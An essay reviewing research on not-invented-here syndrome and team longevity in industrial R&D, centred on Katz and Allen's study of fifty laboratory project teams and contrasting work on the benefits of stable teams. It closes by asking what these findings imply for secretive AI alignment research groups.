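# Not-invented-here syndrome and long-stable teams in industrial R&amp;D, and what they imply for closed AI alignment groups

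## What the not-invented-here syndrome is, and why team age was blamed

Not-invented-here (NIH) syndrome is a tendency to reject or ignore knowledge because it comes from outside one's own group. The phrase comes from industrial research and development (R&D), where engineers applied it to colleagues who no longer thought anyone else could teach them anything. The management researchers Katz and Allen (1980) recorded the engineers' account of the syndrome in *An Empirical Test of the Not Invented Here (NIH) Syndrome*. In that account, a technical group whose membership has hardly changed for several years begins to believe that it has a monopoly on knowledge in its speciality. Its members then stop considering that outsiders might have produced something they need, because they think the competition is too far behind.

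That version includes a claim about time, which the phrase does not need. Clagett (1967), in *Receptivity to innovation*, a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was already writing about how to overcome "N.I.H." Kongsansatean, Danskin and colleagues (2013), in *How Teams Overcome the Not-Invented-Here Syndrome*, a student review of the literature, summarise his material. He studied eight attempts, some successful, to bring new processes developed by a large American firm's central R&D unit into its production sites. "Here" therefore meant the plant, and the outsiders worked for the same firm. In the students' summary, Clagett traced the resistance to a unit's sense of its own identity and to dislike of any change in familiar work. That explanation does not involve how long the people at the plant had worked together.

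The suspicion that team age causes the syndrome came from a different line of research, on how engineers in large laboratories find information. Katz and Allen worked in this area, and later writers on the syndrome usually cite their study of fifty project teams.

### An attitude, a behaviour and an outcome

People use "not-invented-here syndrome" to mean an attitude (disdain for outside ideas), a behaviour (less contact with outsiders) and an outcome (worse work). The definition that Kongsansatean and colleagues quote from *Investigating the Not Invented Here (NIH) syndrome* (1982), the journal version of Katz and Allen's study, combines all three. It describes a project group "of stable composition" that believes it has a monopoly of knowledge, which leads it to reject outsiders' ideas "to the likely detriment of its performance". Accepting this definition means assuming, before studying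 any team, that stable membership goes with arrogance and arrogance with poor results.

Takahashi and Inamizu (2012), in *Mysteries of NIH Syndrome*, complain that Katz and Allen ended up using the name for a fall in performance as team members stayed longer, while most people use it to mean self-sufficiency. The complaint is mostly fair. Katz and Allen begin their 1980 paper by describing that attitude, but then treat the loss of outside contact as the "second part" of the syndrome. They collected logs of conversations and managers' ratings of the work, but did not measure what the engineers thought of outsiders.

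This matters because each of these can occur without the others. An engineer may stop phoning people elsewhere because she is busy, her employer forbids it or her job has become routine, without feeling any contempt. A team that does feel contempt may still meet outsiders every week because a client insists on it. The contempt may even be justified. Katz (1980), in *The Influence of Group Longevity on Project Communication and Project Performance*, expected the attitude to reduce contact "regardless of whether" it is warranted. He also allowed that a group doing simple, routine work in a stable field might lose nothing by its isolation, at least while its technology stays important.

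### The laboratory and its kinds of work

*Organizational Integration of New Technical Staff* (Lee and Allen, 1981) describes a corporate laboratory in a specialised branch of the chemical industry. The laboratory employed about 735 people, 345 of them engineers and scientists. These headcounts match those of the laboratory that Katz and Allen studied, so it is almost certainly the same one. It was on a separate site from the rest of the corporation, including marketing and manufacturing. The professionals belonged to seven departments and, within those, to project teams of three to fifteen people, with each person on only one team. Management had organised the teams around products and technologies, such as fibre forming, urethane and yarn technology, rather than short-lived problems, so people could stay on the same team for a very long time.

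A project group works on one product, while a functional group brings together people who share a speciality and has them work on a variety of problems. Katz and Allen expected project groups to go stale sooner. People who spend years on one product become experts in its difficulties and gradually lose touch with the speciality they trained in, while people in a functional group keep meeting new problems that send them back to theirs.

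The work fell into three categories. Research produces new knowledge, or new concepts and components that are not yet ready for operational use. Development combines known concepts into a distinctly new product or process. Technical service improves the cost or performance of existing products, or opens new markets for them. In a yarn laboratory, finding out why a polymer weakens under heat would be research, designing a new fibre around the answer would be development, and finding a cheaper way to make an existing fibre would be technical service.

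According to the earlier studies that Katz reviews, research teams did better when all their members talked directly with specialists outside the company, such as academics and consultants (external professional communication). Development teams did better when they talked with other divisions of their own company (organizational communication), and they gained nothing, or sometimes did worse, when all their members talked to outside specialists. The classification of technical service was less settled. In April 1980, Katz and Allen grouped it with research, as work that gains from contact with outside specialists. In December, Katz grouped it with development, reasoning that the technology is mature and managers can pass outside news down the hierarchy. Less contact with outsiders could therefore be serious or harmless, depending on who the outsiders were and what kind of work the team did.

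### Why talk mattered more than reading

Government agencies sometimes paid two or three laboratories to work on the same problem at once. Allen (1966), in *The Differential Performance of Information Channels in the Transfer of Technology*, used this duplication to trace where engineers' ideas came from and which sources led to better work. He followed nineteen projects on nine problems, including the design of a lunar rover, a small rocket engine for manoeuvring crewed spacecraft and a very large antenna. Every week, the engineer in charge of a subproblem estimated how likely the team was to choose each solution under consideration. At the end of the project, Allen's group showed him a plot of his estimates and asked why they had changed. Allen counted anything that suggested a possible solution as a "message", and when several sources had contributed to one idea, he credited them equally.

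The engineers could attribute 706 messages to a source. They had worked out 216 by analysis or experiment and remembered 56 from earlier jobs. That leaves 434 that came to them from somewhere else:

| Source | Messages received by engineers |
|---|---|
| Customer (the government agency) | 132 |
| Vendors | 101 |
| Other sources outside the laboratory, such as consultants | 67 |
| Books, journals and other public literature | 53 |
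| Laboratory colleagues not on the project | 44 |
| Other research in the same company | 37 |

The literature accounts for about one in eight of these messages. In the only pair of projects that involved fundamental physics, the scientists got 18 of their 35 messages from the literature.

The counts for customers and vendors include their documents as well as their staff, so the 1966 figures do not measure conversation alone. Allen's *Managing the Flow of Technology* later drew together more than a decade of such studies. Katz reports a clearer finding from that book, that only a small share of the messages that gave engineering teams their ideas came from written material and nearly all the rest came through other people. Katz's explanation is that a scientist's product is largely the published paper, whereas an engineer's product is a physical object. The reasons for its design, and the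 alternatives that were tried and abandoned, are mostly in the designers' heads, so technical documents help most when someone who was there can explain them.

In Allen's data, solutions that drew on outside sources tended to be worse than those that drew on inside ones, which does not support the idea that a team does better the more it talks to outsiders. He compared the sources of better and worse solutions to 27 subproblems for which the customer preferred one laboratory's solution to another's. Seven of the better solutions and one of the worse drew on the laboratory's own staff or the company's other research, but not on vendors or other outside sources. The reverse was true of six of the better solutions and ten of the worse. The numbers are small, but he had found the same tendency in fourteen of fifteen earlier competitions for R&D contracts.

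Allen guessed that teams short of knowledge went looking for it outside and then had trouble using what they got, not that outside advice spoiled good work. People who work in one organisation develop a shared "coding scheme", a set of terms and assumptions that makes talk among themselves quick and talk with anyone else slow and prone to misunderstanding. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on communication in organizations, drawing on Allen, says that science is universal and technology is local. An outside expert may know the chemistry well and still misunderstand the problem, because the company has defined it in terms of its own goals, marketing and habits.

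Allen thought academic scientists were a different case. He cites Warren Hagstrom's study of 179 prominent researchers, whose output of papers correlated far more strongly with talk outside their departments (0.85) than with talk inside them (0.42). Hagstrom counted outside talk only if it was within the researcher's own discipline, and Allen reasoned that such researchers share a coding scheme with their discipline rather than with the colleagues in their department.

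Engineers can get information from outside their team through someone who understands both sides. Allen described such people in 1966 as a possibility worth looking into, and the later literature calls them gatekeepers. They are team members who keep up outside contacts and translate what they learn into terms their colleagues can use. A development team with a good gatekeeper can be well informed even if nobody else on it speaks to outsiders.

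### Group longevity, and the case against time

Group longevity is the average time that a team's current members have belonged to it. It is easily confused with the age of the project. Katz gives the example of an electronics company that had been developing a flat television picture tube for more than 25 years, although the team's members had worked on it for an average of 2.3 years. Group longevity also excludes time spent with the employer before joining the team, so an engineer who has been at the company for twenty years but changed teams last month counts as having one month.

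Group longevity is an average, so it can be the same for very different teams. If five people have each been on a team for five years, its group longevity is five years. It is also five years for a team with one founder who has been there for 21 years and four newcomers who have been there for one year each, though no two of them have worked together for more than a year. Katz knew that the average was incomplete, so he also looked at the spread of tenures. He and Allen treated a team as long-stable if its group longevity was five years or more. Five years is also close to a common estimate of how long it takes for half of an engineer's technical knowledge to go out of date.

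Lee and Allen list three ways a laboratory's staff can keep up with developments elsewhere: they can read, they can talk to knowledgeable people outside, directly or through others, or the laboratory can hire people who already have the knowledge. A team can keep up in the same ways, but if nobody joins, it learns nothing from recruits, and engineers learn rather little from reading. The team then depends almost entirely on conversation with outsiders, which Katz had reasons to expect would decline the longer its members worked together. People prefer predictable work, so over the years they settle into methods that suit them and become committed to those methods. They also prefer to talk to people who agree with them, and after enough years together, those people are mostly their teammates. Members then reinforce each other's confidence that the team knows best.

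Contempt for outsiders comes only at the end of that chain, and much of the chain would work without it, because comfortable routine could be enough to reduce outside contact. A new team could also be full of contempt from its first week, and the argument about time would not explain why.

A closed alignment team works on making AI systems act as their developers intend, and its members may not freely discuss or publish much of their work. Secrecy restricts their conversation with outsiders from the first day, whatever they think of those outsiders. If the team also keeps the same people for years, it loses the knowledge that recruits would bring, so the question Katz and Allen put to their engineers is fair to ask here too. Katz expected isolation to do most harm where the technology changes quickly and the task is complex and calls for invention, and alignment research fits that description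 better than work on yarn does. AI research still differs greatly from work on urethane, and one difference could matter a lot. AI researchers have a large and current public literature, much of it with code they can run, and in that respect they may be closer to Allen's physicists than to his antenna designers.

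## The view that long-stable teams cut themselves off: Katz and Allen's fifty project groups

Katz and Allen tested the engineers' account of the syndrome in the fibre and urethane laboratory. Their evidence was much better than folklore because engineers logged their conversations one day a week, and the managers who rated the teams did not know the study was about how long members had worked together.

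Earlier studies of research groups led Katz and Allen to expect ratings to peak at a group longevity of two to four years. They expected talk with people outside the team to rise and fall in much the same way, and members of older teams to talk more among themselves. The ratings roughly matched their prediction, but talk with outsiders matched it only partly. They were surprised to find that members of older teams talked less to one another.

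### How they measured talk and performance

The laboratory's 345 engineers and scientists worked in 61 project teams, typically of five or six members. Everyone reported how many years and months they had spent on their team. Leaving out one or two people could badly distort a small team's group longevity. Katz explains in his December 1980 paper that the researchers therefore included a team only if they had the tenure and age of more than three-quarters of its members. The fifty teams that met this standard had a group longevity ranging from a few months to almost 13 years, with a mean of 3.41 years.

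On one randomly chosen day a week for 15 weeks, the engineers used a prepared list to mark everyone they had talked to about work that day, and how often. They left out social chat and anything in writing. The response rate was 93%, and both parties reported 68% of the conversations within the laboratory. Katz and Allen could not check conversations with people outside the laboratory this way, because only the engineer filled in a form.

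The researchers sorted the conversations into six kinds. Three appeared in the earlier studies: intraproject (among teammates), organizational (with other divisions of the company) and external professional (with outside specialists). The other three were departmental (with R&D colleagues in the same department), laboratory (with the rest of the laboratory) and operational (with vendors, suppliers and customers).

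To measure performance, the researchers individually interviewed the seven department managers and two laboratory directors. Each manager rated the projects he knew technically, on a seven-point scale from very low to very high. An average of 4.7 managers rated each project, and they largely agreed (the reliability of the averaged ratings was 0.81, where 1 would be perfect).

The managers are unlikely to have marked old teams down out of a belief that such teams go stale. In conversations after the study, Katz found that none of them could easily say which teams had high group longevity. Katz (1982), in *Project Performance and the Influence of Group Longevity*, adds that managers were often surprised to learn that any of their teams averaged five years or more.

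The criteria are more worrying. The managers considered schedule, budget, cost, innovativeness, adaptability and how well the team cooperated with other parts of the company. A team that rarely spoke to marketing could get a lower rating for that, even if its technical work was as good as ever.

### The ratings

Katz and Allen divided the fifty teams into five bands of ten:

| Group longevity | Mean rating | Standard deviation |
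|---|---|---|
| Under 1.5 years | 4.29 | 0.99 |
| 1.5 to 2.4 years | 4.89 | 0.67 |
| 2.5 to 3.4 years | 4.87 | 0.70 |
| 3.5 to 4.9 years | 4.82 | 0.59 |
| 5 years or more | 4.07 | 0.52 |

The three middle bands have almost the same rating, about 4.86, and the long-stable teams are rated 0.79 lower. That gap is large for this laboratory, slightly more than the standard deviation of 0.76 across all fifty teams. The abstract of the journal version, *Investigating the Not Invented Here (NIH) syndrome*, describes the same pattern, with performance rising up to 1.5 years, staying steady for a time and declining noticeably by five years.

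The standard deviation of the ratings was large among new teams, so some of them may have been very good despite the band's low average. It was smallest among long-stable teams. The managers rated all ten of those teams average or below, while the laboratory's best project scored 6.4.

Group longevity accounts for about 20% of the variation in performance between teams. Katz and Allen compared the averages of the five longevity bands and report F(4,45) = 2.89, a result that chance would produce less than one time in twenty. The F statistic compares the variation between the bands with the variation inside them, so the share between bands is (4 × 2.89) / (4 × 2.89 + 45), or about 20%. This slightly overstates the effect of longevity, because sorting fifty teams into five bands at random would account for about 8% on average. At least four-fifths of the variation is therefore among teams of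 similar longevity. Group longevity alone is a poor guide to how good a team was, although in this laboratory a long-stable team was very unlikely to be one of the best.

The choice of bands also made the result look stronger than it is. Katz (1980), in *Project Performance and Group Longevity*, says that the cut-offs at 1.5 and five years came from a smoothed plot of the same data. The effect was probably small, because five groups of ten is an obvious way to divide fifty teams, and the researchers had a separate reason to choose five years, the supposed half-life of technical knowledge.

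Among the 30 teams with a group longevity of at least 2.5 years, Katz and Allen found that ratings fell as longevity rose within each kind of work. The correlations were −0.62 in research (6 teams), −0.39 in development (12 teams) and −0.44 in technical service (12 teams), each significant only at the 10% level. Still, the overall pattern is hard to explain by older teams having duller kinds of work.

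These results compare different teams at one time. Katz and Allen did not follow any team over time, so when they write that performance "declines", they mean that older teams had lower ratings than younger ones. Katz acknowledges this in his December paper and asks for longitudinal studies. The ten long-stable teams may have been mediocre from the beginning, if good teams tended to finish their work and break up.

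### The fitted curve

Katz and Allen wanted to separate what a team gains by staying together from what it loses. They proposed a formula that multiplies a gain by a loss:

Y = 4.89 × X^0.27 × e^(−0.10X)

Y is the team's rating and X is its group longevity in years. The team-building term, X^0.27, grows more slowly each year. It rises by 21% between the first year and the second, but by only 3% between the ninth and the tenth. The decay term, e^(−0.10X), falls by just under 10% every year. The rating therefore rises while the yearly gain is larger than that loss and falls afterwards.

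The formula peaks at X = 2.7 years, where the slope of the logarithm of Y, 0.27/X − 0.10, is zero. It gives a rating of about 4.4 at one year, 4.9 at the peak, 4.6 at five years and 3.4 at ten. The ten-year figure is not very reliable, because the plot that Katz and Allen fitted the curve to has an axis marked only to eight years. By 13 years the formula also gives a rating of 2.7, which is lower than any team in the laboratory scored.

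Katz and Allen suggest that the team-building term reflects members learning one another's abilities and the technology, and that the decay term "perhaps" reflects NIH syndrome. But the formula doesn't include communication or attitudes, and any steady loss would fit it equally well. They acknowledge this a little later, writing that the factors behind the decay are still undetermined.

The curve accounts for over 80% of the variance in smoothed ratings (R = 0.91). Katz and Allen smoothed the ratings by putting the teams in order of longevity and taking a moving average, apparently of ten teams at a time, which removes most of the scatter around the curve. Suppose longevity accounts for 20 parts in 100 of the variance in the raw ratings, and everything else accounts for 80. Averaging ten neighbouring teams leaves the 20 almost untouched, because neighbours have similar longevity, but it cuts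 the 80 to about 8. Longevity then accounts for 20 parts out of 28, or 71%. A close fit to the smoothed ratings is therefore compatible with longevity accounting for only 20% of the variance in the raw ones.

In December, Katz used smoothing only to get a picture of the data, and fitted a simpler curve (a quadratic) to the raw ratings. The curve's multiple correlation with performance was 0.29, so it accounted for about 8% of the variance. He reported this as a significant improvement on a straight line, whose correlation was 0.16. Based on those rounded figures, the improvement would be significant at the 10% level but not at 5%.

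Smoothing also blurs the timing of the decline. Katz and Allen date it from about the fourth year, where their smoothed points begin to fall. But a moving average around that point includes some teams that are past five years, and the raw average for teams between 3.5 and 4.9 years is still 4.82. A plateau followed by a sudden drop would fit the five averages at least as well as a gentle hump. Only the hump would give a manager a reason to change a team in its fourth year, because it implies that the team is already past its best.

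Takahashi and Inamizu object that Katz and Allen smoothed a scatter of points that had no clear trend, and that they chose the intercept arbitrarily. Both objections seem right about the curve. Katz and Allen drew the team-building and decay terms as separate lines and described the gap between them as the improvement that better management might achieve. The size of that gap depends on which term includes the constant 4.89. Their text puts it in the team-building term, which then passes seven, the top of the rating scale, before the end of the fourth year. But they fitted only the product of the two terms, so the data cannot show which term the constant belongs to. The objections apply much less to the averages for the five bands, which come from the raw ratings.

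### Who talked less, and to whom

Three of the six kinds of communication varied with group longevity. Katz's first 1980 paper gives the averages for the same five bands:

| Group longevity | Intraproject (average team = 100) | Organizational (per person per month) | External professional (per person per month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1.5 years | 42 | 17.5 | 0.81 |
| 1.5 to 2.4 years | 101 | 20.3 | 0.98 |
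| 2.5 to 3.4 years | 110 | 30.0 | 2.04 |
| 3.5 to 4.9 years | 180 | 25.6 | 1.83 |
| 5 years or more | 69 | 20.4 | 0.69 |

The differences in intraproject communication are significant at the 5% level, and those in the other two kinds at the 10% level. The intraproject figures are relative because Katz adjusted them for team size, since a larger team has more pairs of people who might talk.

The syndrome should be most visible in external professional communication, which fell by two-thirds from its peak. Members of long-stable teams talked to academics and consultants even less than members of new teams did. But these conversations were rare in teams of every age. At the peak, an engineer had two a month, compared with 30 conversations with other divisions of the company. The unit is uncertain, because Katz and Allen describe their measure as communications per person per week, as do the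 slides for a course on MIT OpenCourseWare. The comparison between age bands is the same with either unit.

The evidence on organizational communication is weaker. Such communication fell by about a third from its peak, but the teams with the highest ratings, those with a group longevity of 1.5 to 2.4 years, talked to other divisions no more than long-stable teams did. Katz and Allen found no strong decline in organizational communication when they calculated correlations for the 30 teams with a longevity of 2.5 years or more, yet their discussion lists it among the kinds that fell.

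Departmental, laboratory and operational communication (the last with vendors, suppliers and customers) showed no clear change with team longevity. In Allen's 1966 study, customers and vendors supplied more than half of the ideas that reached engineers from outside the project. That study covered government contracts, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that "cut themselves off" is too strong, because the contacts that long-stable teams kept may have been at least as useful as those they lost.

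Katz has a good answer to this: the teams lost the contacts they most needed. In December he separated them by kind of work. As longevity rose, research teams lost touch mainly with outside specialists (a correlation of −0.51), development teams with marketing, manufacturing and other divisions (−0.53), and technical service teams with their own teammates (−0.72). In his view, teams withdraw from the people who would demand the most of them and give them the most useful criticism. For example, a development engineer may talk regularly with a supplier but never hear that manufacturing cannot make the product.

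This is the most persuasive form of the argument, although it comes from the same 6, 12 and 12 teams as before. The match is also less impressive for technical service teams than for the other two types, because Katz had by then changed his view of which contacts technical service teams need most.

Talk within the team was highest in teams of 3.5 to 4.9 years and 62% lower in long-stable ones. This was the biggest surprise, because Katz and Allen had predicted that members who came to believe nobody outside knew anything would rely on one another more. Teams that talk less both to outsiders and among themselves seem more like groups whose members no longer find much to discuss.

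By December, Katz was presenting the surprising drop in talk within teams as a prediction. His paper's introduction gives reasons why such talk is likely to fall, and the paper then reports that it did, in the same fifty teams. His reasons may be correct, but he cannot test them with data he had already seen.

### The age of the team and the tenure of its members

An engineer who has spent eight years on a team usually has long-serving teammates too. The figures so far might therefore reflect a habit that individual engineers develop regardless of their team. Katz could check this because the laboratory moved people around in many different ways, and some veterans were working in fairly new teams.

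Katz divided the engineers into those with less than five years on their team and those with five years or more. In both sets, engineers' communication differed significantly between teams of short, medium and long group longevity. Within teams of similar longevity, the two sets did not differ significantly. Katz tried other dividing lines and got very similar results, and he found no clear trend when he compared engineers' communication directly with their own time on the team.

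Veterans kept talking if their teammates were fairly new, and more recent members of long-stable teams were as quiet as the veterans around them. This is the study's best evidence that something happens to the team as a whole. It counts against the simplest alternative, that each engineer gradually goes stale regardless of teammates.

Part of this comparison must depend on a handful of engineers, because the ten teams were small and a team that averages five years or more cannot have many newcomers. With so few people, a real difference between newcomers and veterans could easily fail to reach significance.

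Any team-level cause is also unclear. The members of a team share a product and a manager as well as a history, and a dull product could make them all communicate less. But when Katz asked, people in older teams did not see their technology as changing more slowly or their work as more self-contained.

### Why a stable team might close up

Katz pieced together his account of how teams close up from other people's research on groups and from his own earlier surveys of how employees respond to their jobs. He did not observe a team going through the process. He gives the fullest version in the December paper and a plainer one in his 1982 article in the *Wharton Quarterly*.

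The process begins when a group, wanting certainty, settles into routines. These are useful at first, since nobody could get anything done if every task required a new procedure. Eventually the members value the routines for their own sake and start to avoid anything that would demand a new kind of attention or expose their shortcomings. Katz notes that people at this point are often very satisfied with their jobs, because they have lowered their expectations to match what the job offers. A manager who relied on job satisfaction surveys would not notice that anything was wrong.

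Katz's next explanation is commitment to past decisions. A fibre team might choose one solvent in its first year, reject another as too expensive, and then have to justify that choice to managers for the next six years. If the price of the rejected solvent then halves, the team may never reopen the question, because its members remember having settled it. Katz thinks that long-stable teams are full of such decisions, and that members end up putting much of their effort into protecting their approach from rival methods. He cites Staw and Ross, who found that people who feel responsible for a strategy tend to become more committed to it even when they get bad news about it.

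The third mechanism is selective exposure, the tendency to talk to people who already agree with you. An engineer on the fibre team has little to gain from talking to a consultant who favours the other solvent. Katz adds that people interpret selectively the information that does reach them. If the team hears that a competitor has succeeded with the other solvent, its members can decide that the competitor's fibre must be inferior. On this account, more contact with outsiders would not necessarily help, since the team might explain away what it heard.

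The members also grow more alike. Katz refers to research by Burke and Bennis, who followed groups over time and found that their members' perceptions converged. People who think alike can communicate quickly and with little effort, which Katz sees as an advantage, but they have fewer different ideas to exchange. They may also prefer recruits who will fit in, so even turnover brings in little variety. They lose the ability to tell outsiders apart, until they see all competing groups as "one large inept entity". That contempt gives them another reason to avoid outsiders, and Katz describes the whole process as a vicious circle.

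Katz thinks teammates stop talking to each other because their roles narrow. None of the effects described so far explains this, since people who agree about everything might be expected to enjoy one another's company. Each member settles into a niche, such as testing or dealing with the plant, and everyone knows who handles what and what each person is likely to think, so they have less to ask each other. Katz regards this as a loss, because the team no longer uses much of its own talent and its members stop learning from one another.

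But he also says that people who know each other well have less need to talk, which could equally describe an efficient team. Two engineers who have worked together for eight years may settle in one sentence what would take newcomers an afternoon. We therefore can't tell from a count of conversations whether a team has run out of ideas or no longer needs long discussions.

Katz places these mechanisms within a broader model of how people change during a long spell in one job. It has three stages:

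- **Socialization.** New members learn the local rules, find out what others expect of them and try to prove their worth. In simple jobs this takes a month or two, but in engineering it can take a year or more. Someone who has been with the company for decades has to go through it again after changing teams.
- **Innovation.** Members now understand the place well enough to concentrate on the work. They want challenging assignments, recognition and influence.
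- **Stabilization.** Members try to protect their routines and their independence. They care less about the work itself and more about pay, holidays and pleasant colleagues.

These stages match the ratings, which were low before 1.5 years, high until five years and low again afterwards. According to Katz, the people who are keenest on a challenge at the start lose interest soonest, because they pass through the first two stages faster. He thinks a job that keeps growing can postpone stabilization indefinitely.

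This model describes individuals, but in the fifty teams an individual's own tenure did not predict how much he or she talked. If each engineer moved from innovation to stabilization after several years, veterans should have been quieter than newcomers on the same kind of team. Katz replies that the group determines whether the change happens, because teammates can encourage it or hold it back. He also points out that newcomers are easy to influence because they depend on colleagues to tell them how things work. They will therefore soon pick up the team's habits, such as not phoning the university.

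That is plausible, but it makes the model hard to refute, because the team's influence can explain both a veteran who stays lively and a newcomer who goes quiet. A proper test would follow the same engineers as they moved between younger and older teams, to see whether their habits changed with the team.

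## The view that teams get better by staying together

Many people who study teams think managers break them up too soon. J. Richard Hackman, a Harvard psychologist who specialised in teams, argued this in *Why Teams Don't Work*, a *Harvard Business Review* interview (Coutu, 2009). He called it a misperception that members eventually grow so comfortable that they accept one another's foibles and their work suffers. He had not found "a shred of evidence" that this happens, except in one special type of team. He thought the usual problem was that a team never gets the chance to settle in.

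Hackman's main example was flight crews. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that 73% of the incidents in its database happened on a crew's first day of flying together, and that 44% of those first-day incidents happened on the crew's first flight. Those figures are hard to interpret without knowing how many flights have a newly formed crew, and the share may be high because airlines reshuffle crews constantly. An airline's operations researcher told him that if the two of them flew a trip together, they could expect to wait 5.6 years for the next one. A NASA study is better evidence because it compared crews directly. It found that tired crews who had worked together before made about half as many errors as rested crews who had not.

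Hackman made an exception for R&D teams. He accepted, from a study he did not name, that they need new people to stay creative, but only one every three to four years. Suppose a team of six replaces its longest-serving member every three and a half years. Each person then stays for 21 years, and group longevity averages about ten and a half years, twice the level at which Katz and Allen counted a team as long-stable. To keep the average down to five years, the team would have to replace someone about every 20 months. So even with his exception, Hackman was recommending R&D teams as old as those that managers in Katz and Allen's laboratory rated poorly.

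### What members gain from staying together

Huckman and Staats (2013), in *The Hidden Benefits of Keeping Teams Intact*, give several reasons why people who have worked together before do better. One is that they develop what psychologists call transactive memory, in which each person remembers part of what the team needs and which colleagues know the rest. If one engineer on a fibre team understands dyes and another the spinning machines, nobody has to learn both subjects, but everyone has to know whom to ask. Learning that takes time, and breaking up the team wastes the effort.

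Teams with changing members also benefit from this knowledge. *Conditioning team cognition* (2020), a meta-analysis that pooled the results of earlier studies, found that team cognition was related to performance about as strongly in these teams as in stable ones. Team cognition covers transactive memory and a shared understanding of the task. Staying together may therefore be just one way to get the knowledge, and a manager might give a team some of it faster by telling everyone at the start who has worked on what.

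Members also learn when and how to communicate, so they need less discussion to coordinate their work. The drop in talk within Katz and Allen's long-stable teams could therefore be a sign of efficiency, a possibility Katz's own account left open. But if people talked less because they understood one another better, talk should have fallen from the early years while ratings held up. Instead, talk within teams was highest at 3.5 to 4.9 years, and both talk and ratings were much lower in the oldest teams.

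Efficiency also doesn't explain why long-stable teams had less contact with academics and consultants, because knowing your teammates well doesn't tell you what someone at a university has just discovered. That contact probably matters for inventive work. *Team-Level Predictors of Innovation at Work* (Hülsheger, Anderson and Salgado, 2009), a meta-analysis of 104 studies, identifies external communication as one of the team processes associated with innovation.

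Another claimed benefit is trust, which should let people disagree without worrying about the consequences. Researchers call a shared belief that it is safe to speak up "psychological safety", and it may not grow steadily with time. *Nonlinear effects of team tenure on team psychological safety climate* (2016), a study of 115 R&D teams, describes earlier findings as mixed and starts from the idea that new and long-serving teams feel safer than those in between. If that is right, psychological safety could be lowest around the stage when Katz and Allen's teams were rated highest.

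Hackman also thought teams needed more than trust to produce disagreement. He believed every team needed a "deviant", someone willing to ask why the team was doing the work at all. He warned that leaders often silence such people or push them out, so a team could lose its only deviant in the first year even if everyone else stayed together for many more.

The last benefit is skill that depends on working with particular colleagues. Huckman and Staats describe an orthopaedic surgeon who replaces a knee in 20 minutes, when most surgeons take one to two hours. He has two dedicated teams, including nurses who have worked with him for 18 years. He has also introduced dozens of new techniques, and he says few of them would be practical without colleagues he knows so well. His record is a good counterexample to the idea that a stable team must stop changing how it works. However, he has also standardised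 much else, down to a single brand of artificial knee, so the nurses can't account for all of his speed.

### Familiarity in software projects

Huckman, Staats and Upton (2009), in *Team Familiarity, Role Experience, and Performance*, tested the idea on 1,004 development projects involving 11,376 employees at Wipro, an Indian software services firm. They used personnel records to measure team familiarity, defined as the average number of times each pair of members had worked together in the previous three years, adjusted for team size.

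Huckman and Staats report that teams with 50% more familiarity (for example, three past projects together per pair instead of two) had 19% fewer software defects and 30% smaller deviations from budget. Familiarity predicted performance better than the individual experience of team members or project managers. Years at the firm had no consistent relation to performance, but more years in a particular role were associated with better results.

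*Unpacking Team Familiarity*, which covers three years of projects at a large Indian software outsourcing firm, found that familiarity helped significantly more when people had gained it working at the same location. This suggests that people working side by side learn things about one another that are harder to learn at a distance.

These results do not conflict much with Katz and Allen's. A measure that goes back only three years cannot show what happens to a team after five. The Wipro teams were also temporary, and people moved to other teams after each project. Huckman and Staats say that a team can be familiar even if its members change often, and that "a little bit can go a long way". In Katz and Allen's laboratory, too, teams that had been together for two years had better ratings than new ones.

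### The average across 169 studies

The broadest evidence for staying together is *Team tenure and team performance* (Gonzalez-Mulé, Cockburn and colleagues, 2020), a meta-analysis of 169 studies. It draws on 622 effect sizes, which measure how strongly two things go together. Some concern performance, and others what happens inside a team.

The researchers distinguish three measures of tenure. Additive tenure combines the time that each member has served individually, typically as an average. Collective tenure is the time that members have spent working together, and tenure dispersion is how much their individual lengths of service differ. The two five-person teams from the earlier example of group longevity match on additive tenure and differ on the other two measures:

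| Measure | Five members with five years each | A founder with 21 years and four members with one year each |
|---|---|---|
| Additive tenure | 5 years | 5 years |
| Collective tenure | 5 years | 1 year |
| Tenure dispersion | None | Large |

All three were positively related to team performance, and additive tenure was the most important predictor. Katz and Allen's group longevity is an additive measure, so this result is directly relevant to their finding.

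It also poses a small problem for the view it supports. If teams improved mainly because members learned to work with one another, collective tenure should be the best predictor of performance. Additive tenure includes experience that people would gain even if their teammates kept changing. In the Wipro results, by contrast, shared experience mattered more than individual experience, though years at a firm are not the same as years on a team.

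Gonzalez-Mulé and colleagues also found that team cognition accounted for the link between additive tenure and performance, while members' motivation and feelings about the team accounted for the link for collective tenure. The first result is somewhat surprising, because team cognition includes knowing who knows what, which would seem to depend on time spent together.

Teams with more varied tenure did somewhat better, which is a reason to bring in someone new. If everyone on a team has served equally long, their tenure can only become more varied when somebody joins.

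Success may also keep teams together. *Freshness, Persistence and Success* (2025), a paper on teams of scientists, argues that new teams produce the high-impact work and then stay together to repeat their success. If that happens often, long tenure will be correlated with good performance without causing it. Selection could also make long tenure look harmful, as it may have in Katz and Allen's laboratory if the better teams broke up. To measure the effect of staying together, researchers need collaborations that end for reasons unrelated to how well the work was going.

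### What inventors lose when a co-inventor dies

Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, used early deaths for this purpose. They linked US patents to tax records for 1996 to 2012 and identified 4,714 inventors who had died at 60 or younger. They matched each to a living inventor born in the same year who had applied for the same number of patents by the year of the death. They then compared 14,150 co-inventors of those who had died with 13,350 co-inventors of the matched inventors. The two groups' earnings and patents followed similar paths before the death and diverged afterwards.

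Eight years later, inventors who had lost a co-inventor were earning about $7,000 (4%) a year less than they otherwise would have. Their output of patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, was 15% lower. The gap opened gradually. Jaravel and colleagues think this is because inventions take time, so earlier joint work kept producing results for a while.

The researchers checked whether the survivors' losses came from disruption at the employer. Colleagues at the same firm who had never patented with the dead inventor lost nothing and patented slightly more. The survivors' losses were about as large when one partner worked at a university and the other at a company. When the researchers left out patents shared with the dead inventor, the average fall in patents shrank from about 9% to about 3%, so most of the loss was joint work that the pair could no longer do.

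The evidence suggests that partners build up something valuable over time, which Jaravel and colleagues call team-specific capital. If the survivors had only lost a lucky match, someone who happened to suit them from the start, those with many inventors in their own field nearby should have recovered more easily. They did find new co-inventors sooner, but they lost just as much. The loss also roughly doubled when the pair had first patented together four years earlier.

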